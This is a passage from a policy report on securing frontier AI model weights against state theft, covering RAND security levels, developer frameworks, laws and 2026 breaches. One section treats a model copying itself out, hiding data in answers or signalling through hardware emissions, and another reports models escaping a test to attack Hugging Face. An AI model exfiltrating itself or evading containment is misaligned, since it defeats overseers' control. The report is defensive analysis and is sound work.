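RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could stop a determined and capable state from stealing model weights. It didn't think off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from such a state. The measures it listed mostly require development and construction, because it left out any that would need new scientific research. It gave no date for completing them but said some of the work "may require years", and it expected developers to need help from the national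 security community.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes one attempt to shorten that wait. The institute, an American non-profit, brought together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. The task force wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, rather than to adopt it now. Any preparation that takes longer than six months therefore has to start now.

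The first draft of its standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, deals only with those slow requirements. Secure buildings need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and entrances with two interlocking doors, all of which are hard to add to a finished data centre. Chips take even more planning. The maker has to design in the security features before manufacturing begins, so a developer must ask for them several years before the chip goes on sale. Vetting staff also takes time, and the standard sorts every job into one of five levels according to how much access it gives.

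The target of 2028 or 2029 comes from forecasts about AI research. The standard is designed mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating its research, since a state would have strong reasons to steal a model that could do that. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. If the shorter forecast is right, such a model could arrive in 2027, before the secure buildings are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, without a change of course, automated research will probably come before SL5.

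The standard requires everyone who works on protected models to use a network with no link to the outside world. This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit inside one building. To move out more data than the physical limit allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives.

Private companies lack several protections that only governments have. They can't check someone's background as thoroughly as a state can, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Governments and their contractors can also use stronger encryption equipment and a programme of trusted chip suppliers. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but the drafters aren't sure how much that certificate would be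 worth.

### What would it cost?

The standard's greatest drawback may be that the isolated network has no public connections. A developer could use a model there for its own research but could not offer it to customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect developers to earn more from the most advanced models by using them to speed up research than by serving customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a separate kind of SL5 building for running finished models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. That would allow some outside use, but with limited connectivity and fixed software.

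Research would slow down too, because every program would need testing and signing before it could run inside an enclave, so nobody could write and test code interactively there. Training one model across several sites might become impossible. The draft's best alternative, which it calls speculative, is to carry updates between buildings on drives once a day. Even SL3 would disrupt some current practices. RAND notes that popular tools for finding errors and for studying how models work internally give the user full access to the weights, so a developer would have to replace them or move them into a sealed room. Safety researchers use some of the same tools, so tighter security could also slow their work.

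The experts disagreed most about measures like these, which would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless no more than a few dozen people have access, while others said that cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

A developer that pays these costs alone falls behind rivals that don't. In a plan published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, members of the RAND team use this to argue for government action. They add that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it will spend less on security than the public would want. They call for a national effort over two to three years, led from the White House. Agencies would develop tamper-resistant hardware, help screen staff and rewrite vulnerable software. The government would first build small pilot sites that could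 run models but not train them. It would then build full-scale SL5 data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, and own and run them with private partners.

The plan, like the task force, offers the option of SL5 without a duty to use it. This is sensible given the uncertainty about when dangerous models will arrive, but someone has to pay for the buildings and chips before anyone knows whether they are needed. It also leaves a model exposed while its developer switches to SL5. If a developer discovers that a finished model is dangerous, the chance of theft is 30% a year, and the switch takes six months, there is about a 16% chance that someone steals the model first. The pilot sites would help, since IFP proposes that they also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training.

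### When the model is the thief

Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as a kind of insider. Many of the same defences apply. A limit on outgoing data slows the copying, whoever started it, and a chip that runs only signed code won't run a program the model has written for its own escape. RAND's list for SL4 includes a test that resembles this threat, in which the security team places software inside the protected system that tries to replicate itself and contact the internet.

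The draft standard has no measures aimed specifically at such models, though later versions are expected to include some. Unlike a human insider, a model produces output all day in normal use, which gives it many chances to hide information in ordinary answers. The draft standard also raises the possibility that an advanced model could send signals by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware, and it requires shielded racks partly for that reason. Approval by two people offers less protection if the reviewers rely on the same model to check the code.

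### Is "state-proof" security possible?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed said no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Past breaches support this view, since attackers have got into American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Other experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop everybody.

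The usual answer to the sceptics is that a security level describes a probability, not a guarantee. RAND's wording supports this, since systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop most or all of the attacks in their class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The safe capability ceiling depends on the chance of theft, so a defence that a state sometimes beats can still raise the ceiling. SL5 also includes everything in the lower levels, so it should keep out the far more numerous OC3 and OC4 operations even if the sceptics are right about OC5.

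However, stopping "most" operations may still leave too much risk for a very dangerous model. If there is a 10% chance each year that a state mounts a top-priority operation against a certain developer, and SL5 stops 60% of such operations, the chance of theft is 4% a year. The second model in the earlier worked example, which gave anyone with unguarded access a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, required a yearly chance of theft no higher than 0.5%. SL5 would have to stop at least 95% of the operations to meet that limit.

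Nobody knows whether the true figure is closer to 60% or 95%, because nobody has tested a finished SL5 system against a real state. IFP proposes that American military and intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using the methods of a capable state and the logins of real employees. These exercises would provide much better evidence than expert opinion, but slowly. If the attackers failed in all 20 attacks over five years, their true chance of success could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

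## Which capabilities do developers and laws tie to which level of security?

A developer has to decide how well to protect its next model without years of test attacks to guide it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the protection each capability requires. Laws in the European Union, California and New York also cover weight security, but they mostly let the developer choose the level of protection.

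The table compares version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

| Developer | Capability threshold | Security |
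|---|---|---|
| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
| Google | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Google | Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | SL2+ |
| Google | Has substantially accelerated AI development | SL3 |
| Google | Can do all the work of any team that improves Google's AI | SL4 |
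| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | Can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Can automate or dramatically accelerate research | Roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" security standard |
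| OpenAI | Critical capability in any of the same areas | Extra protection during development, to a standard that OpenAI had not yet written in 2025 |

Google and Anthropic present their security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and neither promises to reach them in every case. OpenAI sets its levels as rules for itself.

### Google's reasons

SL2+ is Google's addition to RAND's scale. It extends SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google suggests a team that deals only with insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and exercises in which testers imitate advanced hacking groups.

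Google sets the security level for weapons capabilities no higher than SL2+ because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. It sets the same level for cyberattack capabilities because it expects automated defence to limit the harm. Manipulation also gets SL2+ because Google expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory, since research on the subject is at an early stage.

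Google raises its recommendation to SL3 once AI has made AI development substantially faster than in the past, warning that the theft of such a model could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. It doesn't recommend a higher level at this stage because the weights alone wouldn't give a thief the company's tools and ways of working. Once a model can do a whole research team's work at about the same cost, Google no longer makes this reservation and recommends SL4, even though the measures may slow innovation substantially.

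The recommendation for cyberattacks looks the least secure of these. Google has only one cyber threshold, so its recommended minimum stays at SL2+ no matter how good a model becomes at attacking computers or how slowly defenders repair their systems. But Google says its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends.

Google tries to act before a model reaches a threshold. It tests for early signs of each capability and sets an alert level slightly below the threshold. When a model reaches the alert level, staff assess how close it is to the threshold and prepare a response. The security recommendation applies to further development as well as to release, which makes sense because a thief can steal a model that no customer has used. Google requires safeguards against misuse by customers only when it gives outsiders access.

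### What does Anthropic promise, and what does it only recommend?

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For these models, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over software updates and third-party applications.

The higher weapons threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and staff who recently finished doctorates at top universities. Such a team might also be able to pay for a theft, and Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. Although the levels differ, both companies match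 the security to the people who would gain most from the model.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

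The doubling refers to results, not to the researchers' productivity. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to 9 times the computing power. At double speed, two such years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 to settle the case where AI tools double the pace of progress but other factors slow it by as much. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace might not change. But someone who stole the model could still use it to speed up research, so the definition is better suited to detecting runaway progress than to judging the value of a stolen model.

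Both SL4 recommendations are for the industry as a whole. In a separate column, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, without naming a RAND level. For both weapons thresholds, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as those of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security measures and safeguards that it adopted in 2025. For automated research, it plans to pursue ambitious security research projects and to keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for threats.

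The plan for automated research also included internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026. Such testing helps protect the product against misuse but does not prevent theft of the model weights.

The gap between the two columns is widest for insiders. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make sure even employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, can't use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to watch for concerning behaviour by insiders, which is a much weaker commitment.

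Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so it would not require stronger weight security for a model that was excellent at hacking but poor at biology and research. OpenAI might place the same model in its most dangerous category.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines a model as having High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires models at the High level to meet its own security standard, which lists kinds of controls such as restricted access, encryption and independent audits. The standard doesn't use RAND's scale, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is closer to SL2 or SL4.

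At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. In 2025 it had not written a security standard for this level, and under its framework it was to halt further development until it had one.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. For AI self-improvement, one way to reach Critical is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. That is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, so the same research progress could cross Anthropic's top threshold while staying well below OpenAI's.

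### What happens when security falls short?

In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. A company with such a rule can respond to weak security by improving it, stopping work, or changing its definition of "adequate".

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that meeting it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders or insiders under a state's control. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

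The company gave a separate reason for each danger that ASL-3 covered. For biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that relatively few employees might be able to steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For models that automate some AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

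The biological argument works only if the thief keeps the model private, since a single employee could publish the weights. It therefore also requires that sophisticated insiders be unlikely to leak what they take, which Anthropic doesn't claim in its note on the change.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's rules required it to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. ASL-3 also added classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

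The rule made Anthropic prepare stronger protection against both theft and misuse before the release. But Anthropic also wrote the rule, narrowed it shortly before it applied, and judged its own compliance. The release is good evidence that a threshold can make a company prepare, but much weaker evidence of whether the company would have held back a finished model if its security had fallen short.

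### From a duty to pause to a recommendation

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on US federal rules as reasons for the change. It also argued that stopping alone could leave the world less safe if less careful developers carried on.

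Anthropic kept part of its duty to delay. It promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A similar promise applies if all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances.

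In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. He credited the company with announcing the change in advance, and acknowledged that the earlier policies had led to ASL-3, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and helped shape laws in California and New York.

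In a second post, thezvi welcomed the reference to SL4 but called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic describes its recommendations as what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, so thezvi reasoned that if Anthropic does less, its protection must be insufficient by its own standard.

His reasoning is hard to fault, though incomplete, and Anthropic largely concedes the point when it says that it can't follow the recommendations alone. But the old promise may have been weaker than its critics remember, because the duty to pause depended on Anthropic's own definition of adequate security, which the company could change, as it did in May 2025. Anthropic is more open about this in the 2026 version, but that version also gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

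### The halt to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then paused all activities involving Astra that didn't meet its new, stricter security requirements.

Those requirements covered both theft and containment, which means keeping a model from acting outside its permitted environment. Among the measures Help Net Security lists, encryption and stronger protection of the weights guard against theft. Isolated test environments, sandboxes (sealed spaces for running programs safely) and limits on which tools the model could use mainly serve containment. Network restrictions help with both, because they can block a thief copying weights or a model trying to reach outside computers.

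Recent events suggest that containment was the more urgent worry. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says OpenAI's response included separating its workloads from other systems and testing their security continuously. OpenAI also built a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

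For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the requirements. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations.

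Astra is stronger evidence than ASL-3 that a security requirement can stop work, because OpenAI delayed part of a valuable model's development for weeks. It is weaker evidence for the framework as it stood, because the 2025 text called for a complete halt to development until OpenAI had a security standard for Critical models. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of requirements it was introducing at the time. Those requirements may amount to the missing standard, in which case OpenAI took about a month to write the standard, apply it and decide that it had met it.

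### A threshold met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its initial public offering, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research. In the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic bases the decision on its overall pace and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

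METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concluded that the models Anthropic had by mid-July could plausibly have crossed the threshold already, although METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the doubling that Anthropic's definition requires. Anthropic can also count acceleration that it only expects, which matters a good deal when the measured figure is this close to the threshold.

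The declaration puts Anthropic at a point where it recommends roughly SL4 security to the industry but hasn't promised to reach that level itself. It must still pursue its own plans for security research and monitoring. It is less clear which of its other promises now apply, because several concern a model that crosses the threshold, while the declaration is based on a trend and on models that don't exist yet.

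On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* says the security work includes highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

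Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's published plan for this threshold didn't require it. Anthropic paused partly for weight security, even though it had given up its general duty to pause. This supports its claim that it still takes the risk seriously. But the company's leaders can end a voluntary delay whenever they want, and outsiders can't check whether the weights are secure enough when it ends.

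### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security should stop, taking into account the model's current and expected capabilities. These attackers must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state.

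Signatories to the Code also commit to keeping a register of all devices that hold unreleased weights, encrypting the weights, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and guarding against models that try to copy themselves out. A draft from March 2025 asked for at least RAND's SL3, but the final version lets developers set their own security target. The security duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

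California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on transparency and sets no minimum level of security. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. It must then follow that framework, and California can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The developer has to report a theft of weights to California as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign state stole its best model, the developer might therefore have nothing to report under this provision for years.

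New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach and requires developers to publish a framework that covers weight security. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

These laws give company policies some legal force, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. California can penalize a developer that falls short of its published security standard, so publishing a vague standard carries less risk than publishing a demanding one. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document, so California may not be able to enforce the SL4 recommendations in the company's main policy.

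The United States came closer to a direct national rule in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to most countries. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It restricted where companies could send and store weights, but a licence requirement does not prevent theft. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

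Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for stricter laws. Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. That power would go further than any of the laws above, but legislators would still have to decide what level of security each threshold requires. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control.

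### Why do companies stop at SL4?

The strictest level in either Google's or Anthropic's policy is SL4, for models that can automate AI research. The draft SL5 standard is mainly for developers of such models. Neither company explains why its policy stops at SL4.

The difference matters because SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a model that can do the work of a whole AI laboratory would be an obvious target for them. Suppose, as before, that there is a 10% chance each year that a state mounts such an operation against a developer, and that SL4 would stop a fifth of them. These invented figures give an 8% annual chance of theft, 16 times the 0.5% limit for the more dangerous model in the earlier example.

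Anthropic's recommendation is particularly hard to reconcile with SL4 because it seems to describe SL5. It says that no group of users, even one backed by a top-tier state, should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic answers that the requirement depends on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, since companies and countries within the regime would not need to treat each other as threats. This could justify SL4 if the most capable states had all joined such a regime, but no existing regime binds them all.

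Cost and feasibility probably explain more, given how long SL5 might take to build and how much it would restrict a developer's business. Google warns that even SL4 may slow innovation substantially and says the whole field would have to adopt it. Google also says it uses RAND's scale because nothing more useful is available, and notes that RAND didn't design the scale for models that automate research.

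These would be good reasons not to promise SL5 by a certain date, but they are weaker reasons for leaving it out of a recommendation, because Anthropic already recommends measures to the industry that it says it can't commit to alone. If keeping such a model from a determined state would take SL5, naming SL5 in the policy would at least show how far current protection falls short. Anthropic's plans include research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers", which suggests that it doesn't regard SL4 as the final goal.

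## How well protected are frontier models today?

The strictest level in the developers' policies is SL4, but outside estimates put the companies at around SL2 or SL3. Security at that level should stop most opportunistic hackers and perhaps a criminal gang, but not a state doing routine espionage. The estimates come from people who know the companies' security teams or read what the companies publish, and none is based on a published test of how hard the weights are to steal.

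### What do developers disclose?

Anthropic publishes more about its security than OpenAI does, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a blog post that calls for stronger protection of the models companies use internally. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes two measures that resemble ones on RAND's SL4 list. Binary allowlisting lets a machine run only approved programs, and a second control limits how much data can leave the network. SL4 calls for hardware to enforce that limit, but Anthropic enforces it through the network, so an attacker who took over the network equipment could presumably raise it.

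Having a few SL4 measures doesn't put a company at SL4, because a thief needs only one gap. The post concludes from Anthropic's published roadmap that the company is still well short of the security it wants to have within about a year. Anthropic's decisions support this. It doesn't claim that its ASL-3 standard stops states or sophisticated insiders, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model partly to protect the weights better. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but it has published less detail about them.

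The models most worth stealing may be ones that were never released. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack refusals, for testing, and they sometimes train a model further on biological data, for example, to find out how dangerous it could become. Because the company doesn't plan to release these versions, it may never check them against the capability thresholds that trigger stronger security. The post proposes that any internal model riskier than the company's best public one should have protection against at least OC4 attackers. This matters most for versions with the additional training, because a thief who steals an ordinary model can remove its refusals but would have to repeat that training without the developer's data and experience.

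Outside reviews have covered questions other than how well model weights are protected. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, dealt with automated research. A reviewer can agree that a company's models pose little risk today without having tested whether their weights could be stolen.

### What do outsiders estimate?

In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish gave an "informed guess" that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He based his guess on his experience and on conversations with people in the field, including members of the RAND team. He also said that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022, himself and a colleague, to a few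 dozen people two years later.

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 task force, estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have started on SL4, while others were much further behind. She said that this was her own assessment and that no company states its level publicly. She mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. RAND's list for SL2 includes storing weights only on servers, so a company with copies on laptops would not meet even SL2.

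*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the most recent of the three estimates, roughly SL3 for leading companies, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that level.

The three estimates suggest slow progress from SL2 to SL3 over about two years. That progress may be real, or the three people who made the estimates may have judged the levels differently. All three estimates predate the intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

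Even at the highest estimate, protection falls far short of what the earlier worked example required. In that example, the less dangerous model was acceptable only if the chance of theft was at most 5% a year. If a state makes one routine attempt a year and SL3 stops half of such attempts, the chance of theft is 50% a year, ten times the limit. Stopping half is a generous assumption for a level designed against criminals and insiders.

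### What have people stolen or reached?

No leading developer of closed models appears to have confirmed that anyone stole its weights. The publicly known incidents are leaks by people who already had the weights, thefts of other secrets, and intrusions that did not reach the weights or were not aimed at them.

| Date | Organisation | What got out, or what people reached | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
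| 2022–2023 | Google | Hundreds of confidential files on AI chips and software | None reported |
| 2023 | Meta | LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers | Yes |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Internal messages about its technology | None reported |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A compressed copy of an older model | Yes |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Information about Claude Mythos Preview and the source code of Claude Code, both exposed by mistake | None reported |
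| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview | None reported |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Internal source code | None reported |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An executive meeting room, where an employee allegedly hid a recorder | OpenAI has seen no sign of it |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages | Anthropic says no |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Customer data, credentials and unfinished models | Yes, according to one report |

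LLaMA and a Mistral model both leaked after their developers had shared the weights outside the company. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the company's model. These leaks show that one recipient is enough to make a model public, but they reveal little about how hard it is to copy weights from a closed developer's servers.

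The Google case is the clearest example of theft by an insider. Thiergart mentions an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. The engineer, Linwei Ding, copied the files to a personal account while working at Google, and in January 2026 a US jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Google had a reputation as one of the industry's leaders in security. However, documents are much smaller than weights, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model for months would hardly slow someone copying a few hundred files.

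In the hidden recorder case, which is still unproven, OpenAI found the device two days after someone plugged it into the back of a television. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI had no indication that the arrested engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. But he had worked there for more than a year, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* adds that he wasn't authorised to enter the room.

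In several of the 2026 incidents, intruders got in through contractors and suppliers. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the same day Anthropic released the model to a limited set of organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the group as reaching the model, not copying it. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access, but its limits on who could use the model had already failed.

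In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code in less than 72 hours. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes the attack as part of security testing. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the researchers started with a malicious image and spent less than $3,000 on AI. They had subscriptions to Claude and to OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

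Three researchers with $3,000 belong in one of RAND's lower attacker classes by budget and team size, and SL3 should stop them easily. Two explanations could reconcile what they did with the estimates. RAND's levels apply to particular systems, so OpenAI may protect its weights at SL3 and its code less well. Or AI may have let a tiny team do what once took a much larger one. Both could be true, and the first is only partly reassuring, since the code can contain methods for improving models.

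The intrusion at Anthropic followed a similar route. Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-based hacking and defence to the American government, attacked the company under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed. Its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software bought from other companies. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post* and said that Anthropic could have done much better.

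Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated what the intrusion means for national security and didn't disclose all its activity. Cathedral has a reason to exaggerate, because a frightening report advertises its products.

Neither team got the weights, but this is weak evidence that they couldn't have, because nothing suggests that either tried. Testers who work for a reward also have to follow rules, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Infobae goes further than this evidence supports. It argues that every AI company is in effect two companies, a highly secure one that builds the model and another that handles salaries and messages with ordinary business software, and that the intruders all entered the second while the first stayed secure. Breaking into the second can also help attackers prepare an attack on the first, since salaries and private messages help a spy work out who has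 access to the weights and who might accept a bribe.

### The nearest thing to a theft of weights in 2026

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, including Notion and Uber. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals broke into the company twice in October. First, a group known for financially motivated attacks stole billing details and credentials. Then attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and used that access to run their own programs on the machines.

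The Russian business magazine Инк lists model weights among the data that Fireworks said had been compromised. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes Fireworks as saying that the attack affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a small number of accounts. Neither report describes the theft of a leading closed model. Still, the break-ins matter to any developer that lets another company host its weights, because the security of those weights then also depends on the host's suppliers.

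Fireworks thinks the attackers mainly wanted to run AI models at other people's expense, a crime known as LLMjacking. Someone who only wants to use a model has little reason to steal terabytes of weights if a stolen login is enough. The developer can cancel the login, but until then the thief can use whatever abilities the product's safeguards allow.

### How much could the record be missing?

A state that steals a model has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. RAND's experts thought the public never hears of most such operations. Ladish cites leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency that support this view, since most of the targets on them don't appear in public reports of attacks.

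The absence of a known theft is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft by a state has a 20% chance of becoming public within a few years. If a state had stolen one model, there would be an 80% chance that the theft had not become public in that time. With three independent thefts, the chance that none had become public would be about 51%.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Admitting a weakness can attract other attackers, alarm customers and, if the company is about to sell shares, frighten investors. The public learned about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only the following year, from the press. Early statements can also be honest but wrong. Fireworks at first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, but later found that the attack had affected both. When a company says it has found no sign that weights were taken,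 it is describing only what its investigation has found so far. Such a statement is more reliable when the company keeps thorough logs and an outsider has examined them.

The law does little to fill this gap, since California requires a report of stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published a letter asking AI companies whether they had a policy for telling the government if a model or agent tried to copy weights out, and if not, why not.

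Daily Sabah reports that a former AI researcher said Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, but he gave no evidence. It is reasonable to assume that states are trying to recruit people at these companies, but it would be a mistake to count his accusation as a known case of infiltration.

### What did the attack on Hugging Face show?

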